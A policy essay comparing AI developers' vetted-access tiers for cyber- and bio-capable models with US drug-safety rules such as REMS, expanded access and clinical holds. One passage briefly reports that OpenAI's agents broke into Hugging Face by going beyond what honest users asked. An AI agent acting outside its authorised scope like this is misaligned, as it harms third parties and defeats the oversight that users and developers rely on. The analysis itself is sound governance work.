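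AI developers will face the same kind of decision when rival models catch up and restricting a model no longer keeps much from attackers. So far they have mostly just announced changes to their rules. In August, OpenAI offered the higher tier of its cybersecurity programme to approved individuals as well as organisations. By late November its help page said individuals could not apply. There may have been a good reason, but the page doesn't give one. The clozapine decision, by contrast, came with a public meeting and published reasons.

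### What vetted users of AI models get

Anthropic revised its programme for security work in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations | Two days |
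| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government identity document and describe the security work, and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, have two testers with professional certificates, and provide a recent report or client reference. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

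Vetting at the lowest tier is therefore much weaker than it was in April, when Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to use Mythos Preview. A freelance researcher with a passport and a plausible account of their work can now apply for a more capable model and expect an answer in two days. The lighter check may well be justified because the lowest tier unlocks less than the others, but results from the first 50 partners are weak evidence about these new users.

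OpenAI started earlier, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that in April the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber and began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

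The next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was at first barely more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests. In one example, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a known flaw. The version of GPT-5.5 for approved defenders wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber did both.

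In August OpenAI split the programme, now part of its Daybreak products, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer blocks, and Daybreak Red gives them specialised ones. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques from ordinary users and 2.0% from Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available to Red users, complied with 95%.

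Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but produced only a small gain, which shows that most refusals of these requests came from the model's own training. The big step is from Blue to Red, so the strictest checks belong there.

Red users may now get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November and considers it better than its general GPT-6 Astra at most security tasks. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI gave the model to selected Red customers first and said that all Red customers would get it "over the coming weeks", without stating any result that would delay the wider release.

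Access for biologists is narrower. Because Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development, Anthropic at first limited researchers in these fields to its Opus models while it set up a Mythos programme with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate verification programme. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. According to techyes, OpenAI has also staggered the release of GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model.

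The programmes differ from a REMS, and from each other, on four main points:

| | Thalidomide REMS | Anthropic, cybersecurity | OpenAI Daybreak | OpenAI, life sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is vetted | Prescribers, pharmacies and patients | Individuals and organisations, by tier | Individuals and organisations for Blue, organisations for Red | Selected institutions, including their biosafety and security |
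| What approval unlocks | At most 28 days' supply | Security work that the safeguards would block | Fewer refusals, and specialised models in Red | More detailed answers, but no help with weapons |
| What the records cover | Enrolment, survey answers and authorisations | Requests and answers, for 30 days by default on Mythos models | Use of the models, unless a customer has a separate agreement not to store data | Use of the models, which OpenAI monitors for abuse |
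| How access ends | The manufacturer can exclude a prescriber or pharmacy | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion after a violation | OpenAI's help page gives no procedure | OpenAI's help page gives no procedure |

The logging rules have exceptions. Some security customers had already arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, and they can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic is also building a system to run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI likewise requires customers who use GPT-6 Cyber without data storage to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

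### Protecting strangers from the user

The people a REMS restricts usually share the goals of its rules. A woman taking thalidomide does not want to harm her baby, so tests and reminders help her. But a ransomware gang that applies for Red Team Access wants to get around the checks, and will forge documents or buy a respectable-looking company if it has to. AI developers use the checks to protect the gang's victims, who are not the applicants.

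US rules for controlled substances, such as opioids, are a closer match. Manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and prescribers must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records and report thefts. Wholesalers must also report suspicious orders. A few drugs, including the narcolepsy drug sodium oxybate, fall under both systems. Criminals have used sodium oxybate to sedate victims, and its REMS is meant partly to prevent misuse and diversion.

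If the DEA revokes a pharmacy's registration, no legal supplier may sell it opioids. AI developers vet their users separately, so a customer that Anthropic removes can still apply to OpenAI or to Google, whose Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails. A shared register of removed users would help prevent this, but it would need a way to correct mistakes, because a wrongly listed researcher would lose access everywhere. The DEA, for comparison, normally has to offer a registrant a hearing before it revokes a registration.

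Pharmacies must keep controlled-substance records for at least two years, while Anthropic keeps Mythos records for 30 days by default. If a company discovers a break-in two months after the attacker used the model, the relevant requests may be gone unless Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them. Longer storage is risky, though, because a security team's requests can reveal unrepaired flaws in its own systems and would be valuable to a thief. A compromise would be to keep the full text for 30 days and a much less detailed record, such as which account used which tier and when, for two years.

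Someone also has to act on the records. Over two years, wholesalers shipped nearly nine million hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. Registration did not prevent this, although the quantities alone should have raised an alarm. An AI developer can see much more than a wholesaler because it can read the requests. If a firm approved to test its own network starts asking for attacks on someone else's, the developer can notice the same day.

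Even perfect vetting of users would not prevent a model from harming strangers by going beyond what an honest user asked for. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, The Next Web reported. The company now urges Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The comparison with a REMS works better for this danger, since an honest user also wants to prevent the harm that the rules are meant to prevent.

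### Diversion

Drug regulators call it "diversion" when drugs leave the legal supply chain through theft, fraud or patients sharing their pills. Access to AI models can leak in similar ways. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor's systems. If the report is right, the weak point was the vendor, and vetting the customers on the Glasswing list more closely might not have prevented the access.

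Developers therefore set conditions on how approved customers protect their accounts. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic asks Red Team customers for background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant login methods. For many of these controls, the customer only attests that they are in place, whereas drug inspectors can visit a pharmacy and count the pills.

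Limiting the number of users also reduces the risk of misuse. Suppose that each account has a 0.1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others. An organisation with 25 accounts then has about a 2.5% chance of at least one compromise per year, and one with 75 accounts has about a 7% chance. Across 200 organisations with 75 accounts each, the developer should expect about 15 compromised accounts a year. The 0.1% is invented, but at any realistic rate a large programme will have some compromised accounts, so the developer has to plan for detecting them. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses all access under the programme until it is back within the limit.

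A thief can use a stolen account repeatedly, and against as many targets as the account allows, while a stolen bottle of pills runs out. But the developer can close the account, and nobody can recall pills from a street dealer. A quick response therefore matters more for AI access than for drugs.

Customers could also pass on access deliberately, by building the model into something they sell. OpenAI banned this in its June rules for Trusted Access. The same month, it created a separate programme that lets approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic allows an approved firm to do security work for clients if the firm's own staff operate the model and the clients receive only finished, reviewed work. This resembles a drug that patients may receive in hospital but may not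 take home.

### When the supplier chooses who may compete

Restricted distribution can protect a manufacturer's sales as well as its patients. To win approval for a generic drug, a company has to buy samples of the original and show that the two are equivalent. Some manufacturers refused to sell samples, often arguing that their REMS did not allow it. Others restricted distribution without a REMS. Turing Pharmaceuticals did so with Daraprim, a treatment for a parasitic infection, after raising its price to $750 a pill.

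The 2007 law barred manufacturers from using REMS conditions to block generic competitors, as the Congressional Research Service (2017) noted, but generic companies had no quick way to enforce this until Congress passed the CREATES Act of 2019. For a drug under a strict REMS, the generic company first gets the FDA's authorisation to obtain samples. The manufacturer then normally has 31 days to sell it enough of the drug on commercially reasonable terms. If the manufacturer refuses without a valid defence, a court can order the sale, award legal costs and impose a penalty of up to the revenue the drug earned during the delay. The Act also made it easier for a generic company to run its own comparable safety programme instead of sharing the original manufacturer's.

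AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, because they sell security products themselves. OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, and Shao cites a forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity will reach $51.3 billion this year. Anthropic's product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2, but other security companies cannot yet get approval for a product that lets their customers prompt Mythos directly. This limit has a sound safety reason, since Anthropic would not know who those customers were, but Anthropic both judges that reason and benefits from the limit.

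Applying the CREATES Act's rules unchanged to AI models would go too far. Congress wants generic companies to copy drugs once the patents expire, but no US policy entitles a rival developer to copy Mythos, and a rival might release its copy with weaker safeguards. A narrower rule could still help security firms and independent evaluators. It might require a developer to answer their applications within a month, give a specific safety reason for any refusal, and accept review by someone who does not compete with the applicant.

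### Should regulators run the access tiers?

One proposal would take decisions about who may use a model away from developers. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that existing safety frameworks set out what developers should do as models become more capable, but cover little about who may use them. The Next Web made a similar point in August about OpenAI's framework. The framework rates a model's capability, and GPT-5.6-Cyber got the same "High" rating as GPT-5.6 Sol even though the Cyber model refuses far fewer dangerous requests.

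Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes and an international standards body to define three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Education and training, with deliberately limited models | Anyone, even anonymously, with open weights |
| 2. Exploration | Research and development | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable systems and the most serious uses | Vetted organisations only, with full logging and no downloadable weights |

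A system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its use and safety record. The highest score decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>domain</sub>, *T*<sub>safety</sub>)

Using the maximum prevents a developer from offsetting a dangerous ability with good scores elsewhere. A model with the hacking skills of Mythos would stay in Tier 3 even if it could act only when prompted and its developer sold it as a teaching aid. But the rule can restrict systems that don't need restricting. Toh and Jain place anything offered for operational use in aviation or critical infrastructure in Tier 3, so a simple program that sorts an airline's maintenance records might be subject to the same controls as Mythos.

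Toh and Jain's formula also leaves open the hardest choice, which is how fast the permitted breadth of access must fall as capability rises. They acknowledge that the tiers depend on a young science of evaluation, that restrictions would concentrate capable models in fewer hands, and that some developers abroad would publish model weights anyway.

A regulator that ran the tiers would remove the developers' conflict of interest, but it would need many more staff than CAISI's 30 or so to vet thousands of users. Dividing the work as a REMS does would be more practical. The regulator could approve each developer's criteria for vetting, logging and removing users, and the developer could process applications and report leaks, misuse and wrongly rejected applicants at fixed dates. Officials would review individual applications only for the most dangerous uses, as they already do for Anthropic's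 Specialized Access.

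## Early access for those with an urgent need

AI developers admit people to their security programmes mainly because of who they are and what job they do. Drug law can also allow people who badly need a product to get it before it goes on sale, through expanded access, often called compassionate use. A hospital under cyberattack could make a similar case for early access to a restricted AI model.

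### What a patient has to show

The present rules date from the FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009). Before a patient can take the drug, the agency must find that:

- the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease
- no comparable or satisfactory alternative exists
- the potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable for that disease
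- supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could support its approval

A disease counts as serious if it substantially affects daily life, and a patient can qualify before becoming very ill.

The condition about trials protects future patients. People who can get a drug directly have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and without trials nobody learns whether the drug works. The largest expanded access programme in US history gave Covid-19 patients plasma from people who had recovered. It had more than 100,000 participants, according to NYU Langone's *Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access Frequently Asked Questions*. Because it had no control group, randomised trials such as Britain's RECOVERY were needed to show that plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

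Expanded access comes in three sizes, each with conditions of its own:

| Programme | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| One patient | The doctor judges that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease, and the patient cannot get the drug through a trial or another programme |
| Intermediate-size group | There is enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about the same size, and at least early evidence that the drug works or plausibly could |
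| Widespread treatment | Controlled trials are under way or complete, the company is actively seeking approval, and there are normally Phase 3 data or compelling Phase 2 data (less may do if the disease is immediately life-threatening) |

The FDA requires stronger evidence as the number of patients grows. When it receives many similar requests to treat individual patients, it can ask the company to set up a group programme instead.

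### Who has to agree

Expanded access requires a doctor willing to supervise the treatment, a company willing to supply the drug, and a patient who accepts the risks after hearing about them. The FDA and an institutional review board then review the plan. The board is an ethics committee, and its checks include whether the consent form makes clear how little is known about the drug. According to the FDA's *Expanded Access* page for physicians, an FDA official can authorise treatment by phone in an emergency. The written request must follow within 15 working days.

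The FDA decides emergency requests for expanded access the same day and others in a median of four days, according to NYU Langone. It allows more than 99% of all requests. Its review is still useful, because in a sample of 150 requests, 11% were changed in response to the agency's comments, for example by adjusting the dosing schedule. In fiscal year 2021, the FDA let 2,277 requests proceed, all but 29 of them for single patients.

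The 99% figure leaves out patients whom companies turned away, since a doctor needs the company's agreement before applying to the FDA. A company has to publish its policy on such requests, but it has no duty to grant any. It may refuse because it is short of the drug, or because it fears that a bad reaction in a very sick patient will count against the drug later. That fear seems exaggerated. The FDA's *Expanded Access* page for companies cites a review of more than 10,000 expanded access cases, connected with over 1,000 commercial applications to test drugs. The review found only two clinical holds, which are FDA orders to delay or suspend a study.

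### From AIDS to Right to Try

Patients have long pressed for access to unapproved drugs, and they have sometimes been wrong about them. In the 1970s, 27 states tried to legalise laetrile, a supposed cancer cure that releases cyanide, as Christopher Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, recalled in a talk reported by the Center for Biosimilars. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the drug laws made no exception for terminally ill patients.

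The AIDS epidemic greatly strengthened the case for early access, because young people were dying of a disease with hardly any treatment. Until 1987, the FDA had allowed treatment with experimental drugs only informally. That year it issued a rule that let companies give promising drugs to broad groups of patients before approval. Activists wanted more, and in October 1988 they held a large protest at the agency's headquarters. In 1989, the maker of didanosine, an HIV drug, supplied it to thousands of patients outside its trials while the trials continued.

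The 1987 rule had no criteria for granting access to individual patients. Critics complained of inconsistent decisions and of preferential access for some groups, and in 1997 Congress wrote conditions for expanded access into law. The detailed rules of 2009 were partly a response to the same complaints. At that time, access was still better for people with cancer or HIV than for those with other serious diseases, and better at sophisticated hospitals than elsewhere.

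Meanwhile, a patient group called the Abigail Alliance had gone to court. It was named after Abigail Burroughs, a student who died of cancer at 21 after failing to get experimental drugs. The group argued that terminally ill adults had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed Phase 1, partly by analogy with self-defence. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to treat the claim as one about a fundamental right. In 2007 the full court reversed that decision by eight to two in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*. It found no such right in the nation's history and tradition, and pointed to the long record of drug regulation. Even if the group had won, companies would not have had to supply the drugs.

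Supporters of early access had more success with legislators. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian organisation, drafted a model "right to try" bill, and in 2014 Colorado became the first state to adopt it. The federal Right to Try Act followed in May 2018. It lets a patient with a life-threatening disease take a drug without approval from the FDA or an ethics board, provided the drug has completed Phase 1 and is still in active development. The Act protects companies that supply these drugs from lawsuits, but they can still refuse to supply them.

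Hardly anyone has used the Right to Try Act. The FDA's reports list 12 uses from 2018 to 2022 and four in 2023. NYU Langone's group, which opposes the law, thinks companies see no advantage in it because, if a drug harms someone, they would rather be able to say that the FDA had reviewed the treatment. The Act also removed only the FDA's review, which took four days and almost never ended in refusal. Companies can still refuse to provide the drug.

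A right-to-try law for AI would probably achieve just as little, because it is the developer that has to open the account.

### The argument for AI

The case for giving someone early access to a dangerous-capability model rests on four premises:

1. Some users face grave harm before the model is due for general access.
2. No weaker model, or other tool they can get, will do.
3. Early access would help them in time.
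4. The added risk is acceptable.

If all four premises are true, the developer has a strong reason not to make these users wait. They match the FDA's conditions fairly well, except that none concerns interference with trials. Interference is a smaller problem for AI, since experts can attack a model's safeguards whether or not a hospital is using it. It would matter in a randomised trial of the model's benefits, because the control group has to wait for access.

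Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), contains a provision based on need. It directs the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. But when President Trump announced a task force in October to coordinate with infrastructure operators and AI companies, CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

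Whether the premises hold depends on the user. The cases below are hypothetical.

### A hospital or a small utility under attack

Suppose criminals have used ransomware to lock a rural hospital's records, and ambulances are going elsewhere. The harm is grave, but the hospital may not need a restricted model. In the first hours, staff have to disconnect infected machines, find clean backups and call in experts. Public models can help with some of the technical work, such as analysing malware. Mythos might help more if the attackers got in through an unknown flaw, or if a mistake in the ransomware would let the hospital recover its files.

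Even then, a small hospital may have nobody who can use the model well. Using it on the hospital's network would also be very unsafe, because intruders who can read the staff's passwords could take over the new account.

Expanded access avoids a similar problem by putting a licensed doctor in charge of the treatment. The nearest equivalent to that doctor is an incident-response firm that already has vetted access and works from its own computers. Anthropic's rules let approved firms do security work for clients, so the hospital could get most of the benefit without having its own account.

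If no approved firm is free, the developer could copy the FDA's emergency procedure. Someone on call could grant access by phone, for one incident and a fixed number of days, if the user agrees to file a report within 15 working days. Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest security tier is quick for a routine application, but a hospital that is turning ambulances away would need access sooner.

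A water utility under attack could use the same procedure. A utility that nobody has attacked yet is a harder case. It could argue that its old control systems are bound to attract attackers, just as a patient can qualify for expanded access before becoming very ill. But nearly every organisation has flaws that a capable model could find, so if exposure alone counted as urgent need, early access would soon become general access. A developer could instead require evidence that attackers are already targeting the same type of equipment.

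The utility also has to be able to act on the results. Finding 50 flaws in a pump controller does little good if the manufacturer no longer issues updates. If many utilities use the same controller, it would make more sense for one approved firm to search it once and send them all the repairs, much as the FDA replaces many individual requests with a group programme.

### A laboratory facing an outbreak

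A public health laboratory studying a new virus can more easily show the harm a delay would cause. If cases double every week, a two-week review means four times as many cases by the time the laboratory gets the model.

The laboratory also has a better case than the hospital that the public version would not meet its needs, because Anthropic's safeguards send many professional biology questions to a weaker model. It is less clear how much the stronger model would help. It might speed up the analysis of the virus's genome or the design of a diagnostic test, but the laboratory would still need samples and reagents, and a vaccine would still need trials in people.

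The added risk is hardest to judge here. A vaccine designer and a weapon maker may both want to know how a virus evades immunity, so the laboratory may need the answers that the developer most wants to block. Trustworthy staff reduce the risk of misuse, but a weapon maker could still get the answers through a stolen account or a careless publication.

Developers can do much of the checking before an outbreak by approving laboratories, testing their security and agreeing on the tasks that the model may help with. Access would then start only when a health authority declares an emergency. Similarly, the Emergency Use Authorization in US drug law lets the FDA temporarily allow unapproved products during a declared emergency. Access to the model should lapse unless someone renews it, because emergencies can last a long time, as with the Covid-19 emergency in the United States, which lasted more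 than three years.

### A government outside the first group

A foreign government that was not among a developer's first partners may face the same attackers as the United States but have weaker defences. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, stresses how exposed such governments are. When a US order in June led Anthropic to take its newest models offline, allies learned that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight.

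RUSI expects restrictions to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Where these alternatives are good enough, they weaken the premise that those seeking early access have no other option, though Washington is unlikely to welcome this outcome.

The government could also be an attacker. Its spies may want to exploit the same flaws that its defenders want to repair, and an AI developer has little chance of inspecting what an intelligence agency does. The government could misuse its own account just by deciding to, without anyone having to steal it, as they would with a hospital's account.

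Sharing repairs may therefore be better than sharing the model. Fixes to Windows or Linux protect ministries everywhere, whoever found the flaws. For software that only one country uses, such as its tax system, an approved firm could search for flaws and give the government the results. This would not satisfy a government that reasonably wants to keep its tax system's weaknesses secret from foreign companies.

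Some foreign officials, such as those at Britain's AISI, already have early access to models for testing. But RUSI rightly distinguishes this from access for defending computer systems, which a country can lack even if it has access for testing.

### Harm to people who never agreed

The main objection to need-based access is that, unlike patients, the people put at risk may not have consented. A patient who takes an unapproved drug accepts a risk to their own body. But if a thief takes over a hospital's access to Mythos, the victims may be a bank's customers in another country, and the hospital had no right to accept that risk for them.

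The FDA's conditions contain no test for harm to bystanders, presumably because a cancer drug rarely causes any. For a single patient, the doctor compares the probable risks to that patient from the drug and from the disease. An AI developer would have to compare a benefit to some people with a risk to others.

Defenders of early access can reply that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. The hospital's patients did not choose to have their operations cancelled, nor did people who catch a virus while a laboratory waits for approval agree to the wait. The reply seems right on this point. If strangers may suffer either way, consent cannot settle the matter, and the developer has to justify refusing access as well as granting it.

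One way to compare the two is by expected harm. Let *q* be the chance that access prevents a harm of size *H*, and let *r* be the chance that it leads to a leak or misuse that causes harm *L*. Access reduces expected harm if

*qH* > *rL*

Suppose the model would prevent the damage in one emergency out of five, and a leak would do 500 times as much damage as the emergency. Access is then worthwhile only if *r*, the chance of a leak, is below 0.2/500, or one in 2,500. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the developer can greatly reduce *r*, for example by working through a firm that already has access.

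*L* depends on what the thief gets. Stolen weights are much worse than a stolen account, so a government that asked to run the model on its own computers would need a far stronger case than one that asked only for an account. *L* is smaller if attackers can already get a similar model elsewhere. Need-based access is therefore easiest to justify when attackers have a similar model and some defenders still don't.

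Many people think a company is more responsible for harm done with its product than for harm it fails to prevent. On that view, a developer should grant early access only if the expected benefit is well above the break-even point.

Case-by-case decisions can also hide the cumulative risk. If each grant of access carried an independent 1 in 2,500 risk of a leak, 1,000 grants would have about a 33% chance of producing at least one. A developer could do as the FDA does and require stronger evidence once there are many individual requests.

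The ethics board in expanded access looks after the patient, so an institutional biosafety committee is a better precedent for representing the strangers. Under long-standing US National Institutes of Health guidelines, these committees review research with genetically engineered material and must include at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. A developer could likewise give outsiders seats on the panel that hears emergency requests.

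### Who chooses the trusted partners

More organisations will want early access than a developer can safely admit, so someone has to choose among them. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for covered frontier models. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, no deadline for answering applicants and no appeal process, and it creates no right enforceable in court.

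On 1 August, officials finished the framework that was to supply the details, but they showed it only to selected companies, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish it. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay confidential, but warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' position. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

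Companies want to be on the early-access list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Members can repair their systems before their competitors can, and RUSI adds that the status itself may be worth money.

This gives officials a valuable favour to hand out. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* expresses the fear of favouritism in a heading, "Want early access? You'd better be on our side". Secret criteria make that suspicion hard to answer, even if officials never choose partners for political reasons, because a rejected company cannot tell whether it failed a security check or displeased an official.

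The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, publish criteria for early access after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", so an organisation might qualify because it runs a power grid or maintains widely used software. Officials would still have to judge who meets the criteria, but outsiders could check the chosen partners against them. The FDA's history suggests that this is worth doing early, since ten years passed between its first rule on expanded access and the law that addressed the complaints of favouritism.

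When several applicants meet the published criteria, someone still has to decide who goes first. Drug companies face this problem when a drug is scarce. In 2015, the drug company Janssen worked with NYU's medical school to set up an outside committee of doctors, ethicists and patient representatives. The committee reviewed requests for a new cancer drug without seeing the patients' names, and Janssen made the final decisions.

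An AI developer cannot ignore names, because it has to know whom it is trusting. But it could have a security team check each applicant's identity and defences while an outside panel ranks the applicants by need, using descriptions without names. The panel would sometimes guess who an applicant was, since a small country may have only one grid operator, but an official would still find it harder to move a friend up the list.

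## Who can stop a drug trial, and by what rules

Early access to a risky product is easier to defend if someone can end it quickly. In a US drug trial, four parties can stop it on their own authority: the doctor who runs the trial at each site (the "investigator"), the company that sponsors it, an ethics board and the FDA. A fifth party, the data monitoring committee, usually has the best evidence but can only recommend stopping.

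### What happens if the FDA does nothing

A drug trial can begin if the FDA doesn't impose a clinical hold during its 30-day review, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 312.40 General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). Any other comments from the agency on the plan are only advice, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 312.42 Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). But a company that has applied to sell a drug has to wait for the FDA's approval, even if the agency misses its target date.

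The two defaults suit the number of people at risk. A trial exposes a limited number of volunteers who know the drug is experimental, while millions of people may take an approved drug. If an overworked agency falls behind, a bad trial may begin or a good drug may be delayed, but a bad drug will not go on sale as a result.

The 30-day default does not apply to emergency research on patients who cannot consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* requires the FDA's written authorisation for these trials. The patients cannot protect themselves by refusing, so it makes sense to require an official to agree first.

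### What each party sees

In most large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is in the control group. This "blinding" prevents their expectations from affecting the results, but it also makes some harms hard to notice. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. A single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, can be enough to make researchers suspect the drug. But some older patients will have heart attacks whatever they take, so researchers can detect an effect on heart attacks only by comparing the two groups.

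Usually, only the data monitoring committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see that comparison during the trial. The five parties' powers are as follows:

| Party | What it usually sees | What it can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Their own patients, without knowing who got the drug | Take a patient off the drug, or stop the trial at their site | At once |
| Sponsor | Reports of harm from every site, but no comparison of the groups | Stop the whole trial | At once, and within five working days of finding an unreasonable risk |
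| Ethics board | The trial plan and reports of problems, but no comparison of the groups | Suspend or end its approval at the sites it oversees | As soon as it meets |
| Data monitoring committee | Benefits and harms in each group | Recommend that the sponsor change, pause or stop the trial | At scheduled meetings, or an extra one if needed |
| FDA | The application, the sponsor's reports and data on related drugs | Order a hold, or end all trials under the application | By phone, the same day |

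Investigators also have an ethical duty to stop unsafe trials. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* quotes an earlier version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, which required doctors to stop a study immediately if its risks outweighed its potential benefits. But a doctor with 20 patients in a trial of 3,000 will rarely have enough evidence to judge this.

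The regulations reproduced by FindLaw require a sponsor to end any trial it finds to present an "unreasonable and significant risk" and to notify the FDA. An ethics board can withdraw its approval after unexpected serious harm, or if researchers break its requirements. The board must give its reasons and promptly report the decision to the investigator, the institution and the FDA, according to the FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting*.

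The data monitoring committee typically has three to nine outside experts and meets once or twice a year, according to *Lecture 4* of the University of Washington's course on monitoring trials. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, but the FDA advises that they have no other financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable as members. The law requires a committee only for emergency research done without participants' consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one if participants risk death or serious illness.

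The committee is the best-informed party, but it can only give advice. This arrangement keeps the sponsor from seeing results that might tempt it to change the trial in its own favour. Its weakness is that the sponsor, which has money at stake, can reject the advice. Sponsors almost always accept it, according to the University of Washington. The FDA recommends that sponsors report all of the committee's safety recommendations to the agency, which can impose a hold if a sponsor ignores a serious one.

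Any one of the four parties with the authority to stop a trial can do so alone. If each independently had a 50% chance of noticing a serious danger, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The real chance is lower because the ethics board and the FDA rely heavily on the sponsor's reports, so a sponsor that hides a problem can mislead both.

### How a clinical hold works

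The FDA can put a trial on hold in any phase because of its risks. In Phases 2 and 3, it can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to answer its question, according to *IND Application Procedures*. This means the agency can stop a trial that is not especially dangerous, since even a small risk is hard to justify if nobody will learn anything.

The FDA can also put a study without a proper control group on hold if it interferes with a controlled trial, for instance by attracting the patients that trial needs. It can generally do the same to a trial for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes if the sponsor excludes men or women who could have children just because the drug might harm their fertility or a future baby.

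A hold proceeds in these steps:

1. The FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor first, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger.
2. A senior official, usually the director of the division reviewing the drug, issues the order. It can cover all or some of the sponsor's trials of the drug.
3. The sponsor stops enrolling patients. Those already in the trial come off the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.
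4. Within 30 days, the FDA sends the sponsor a written explanation.
5. The sponsor answers every problem in writing.
6. The FDA reviews the complete response within 30 days. The trial can resume only after the agency notifies the sponsor that it may.

If the FDA used all its time and the sponsor replied on the day it received the explanation, the hold would last about 60 days. Most of the delay can come from the sponsor, which may have to run new animal studies or change how it makes the drug. A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration through the FDA's ombudsman and dispute procedure, but the trial stays on hold in the meantime.

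A sponsor can start a trial if the FDA misses the 30-day deadline, but once the FDA has imposed a hold, the sponsor has to wait for an answer even if the agency is late. The FDA needs some evidence of a problem to impose a hold, and the sponsor then has to show that it has solved the problem.

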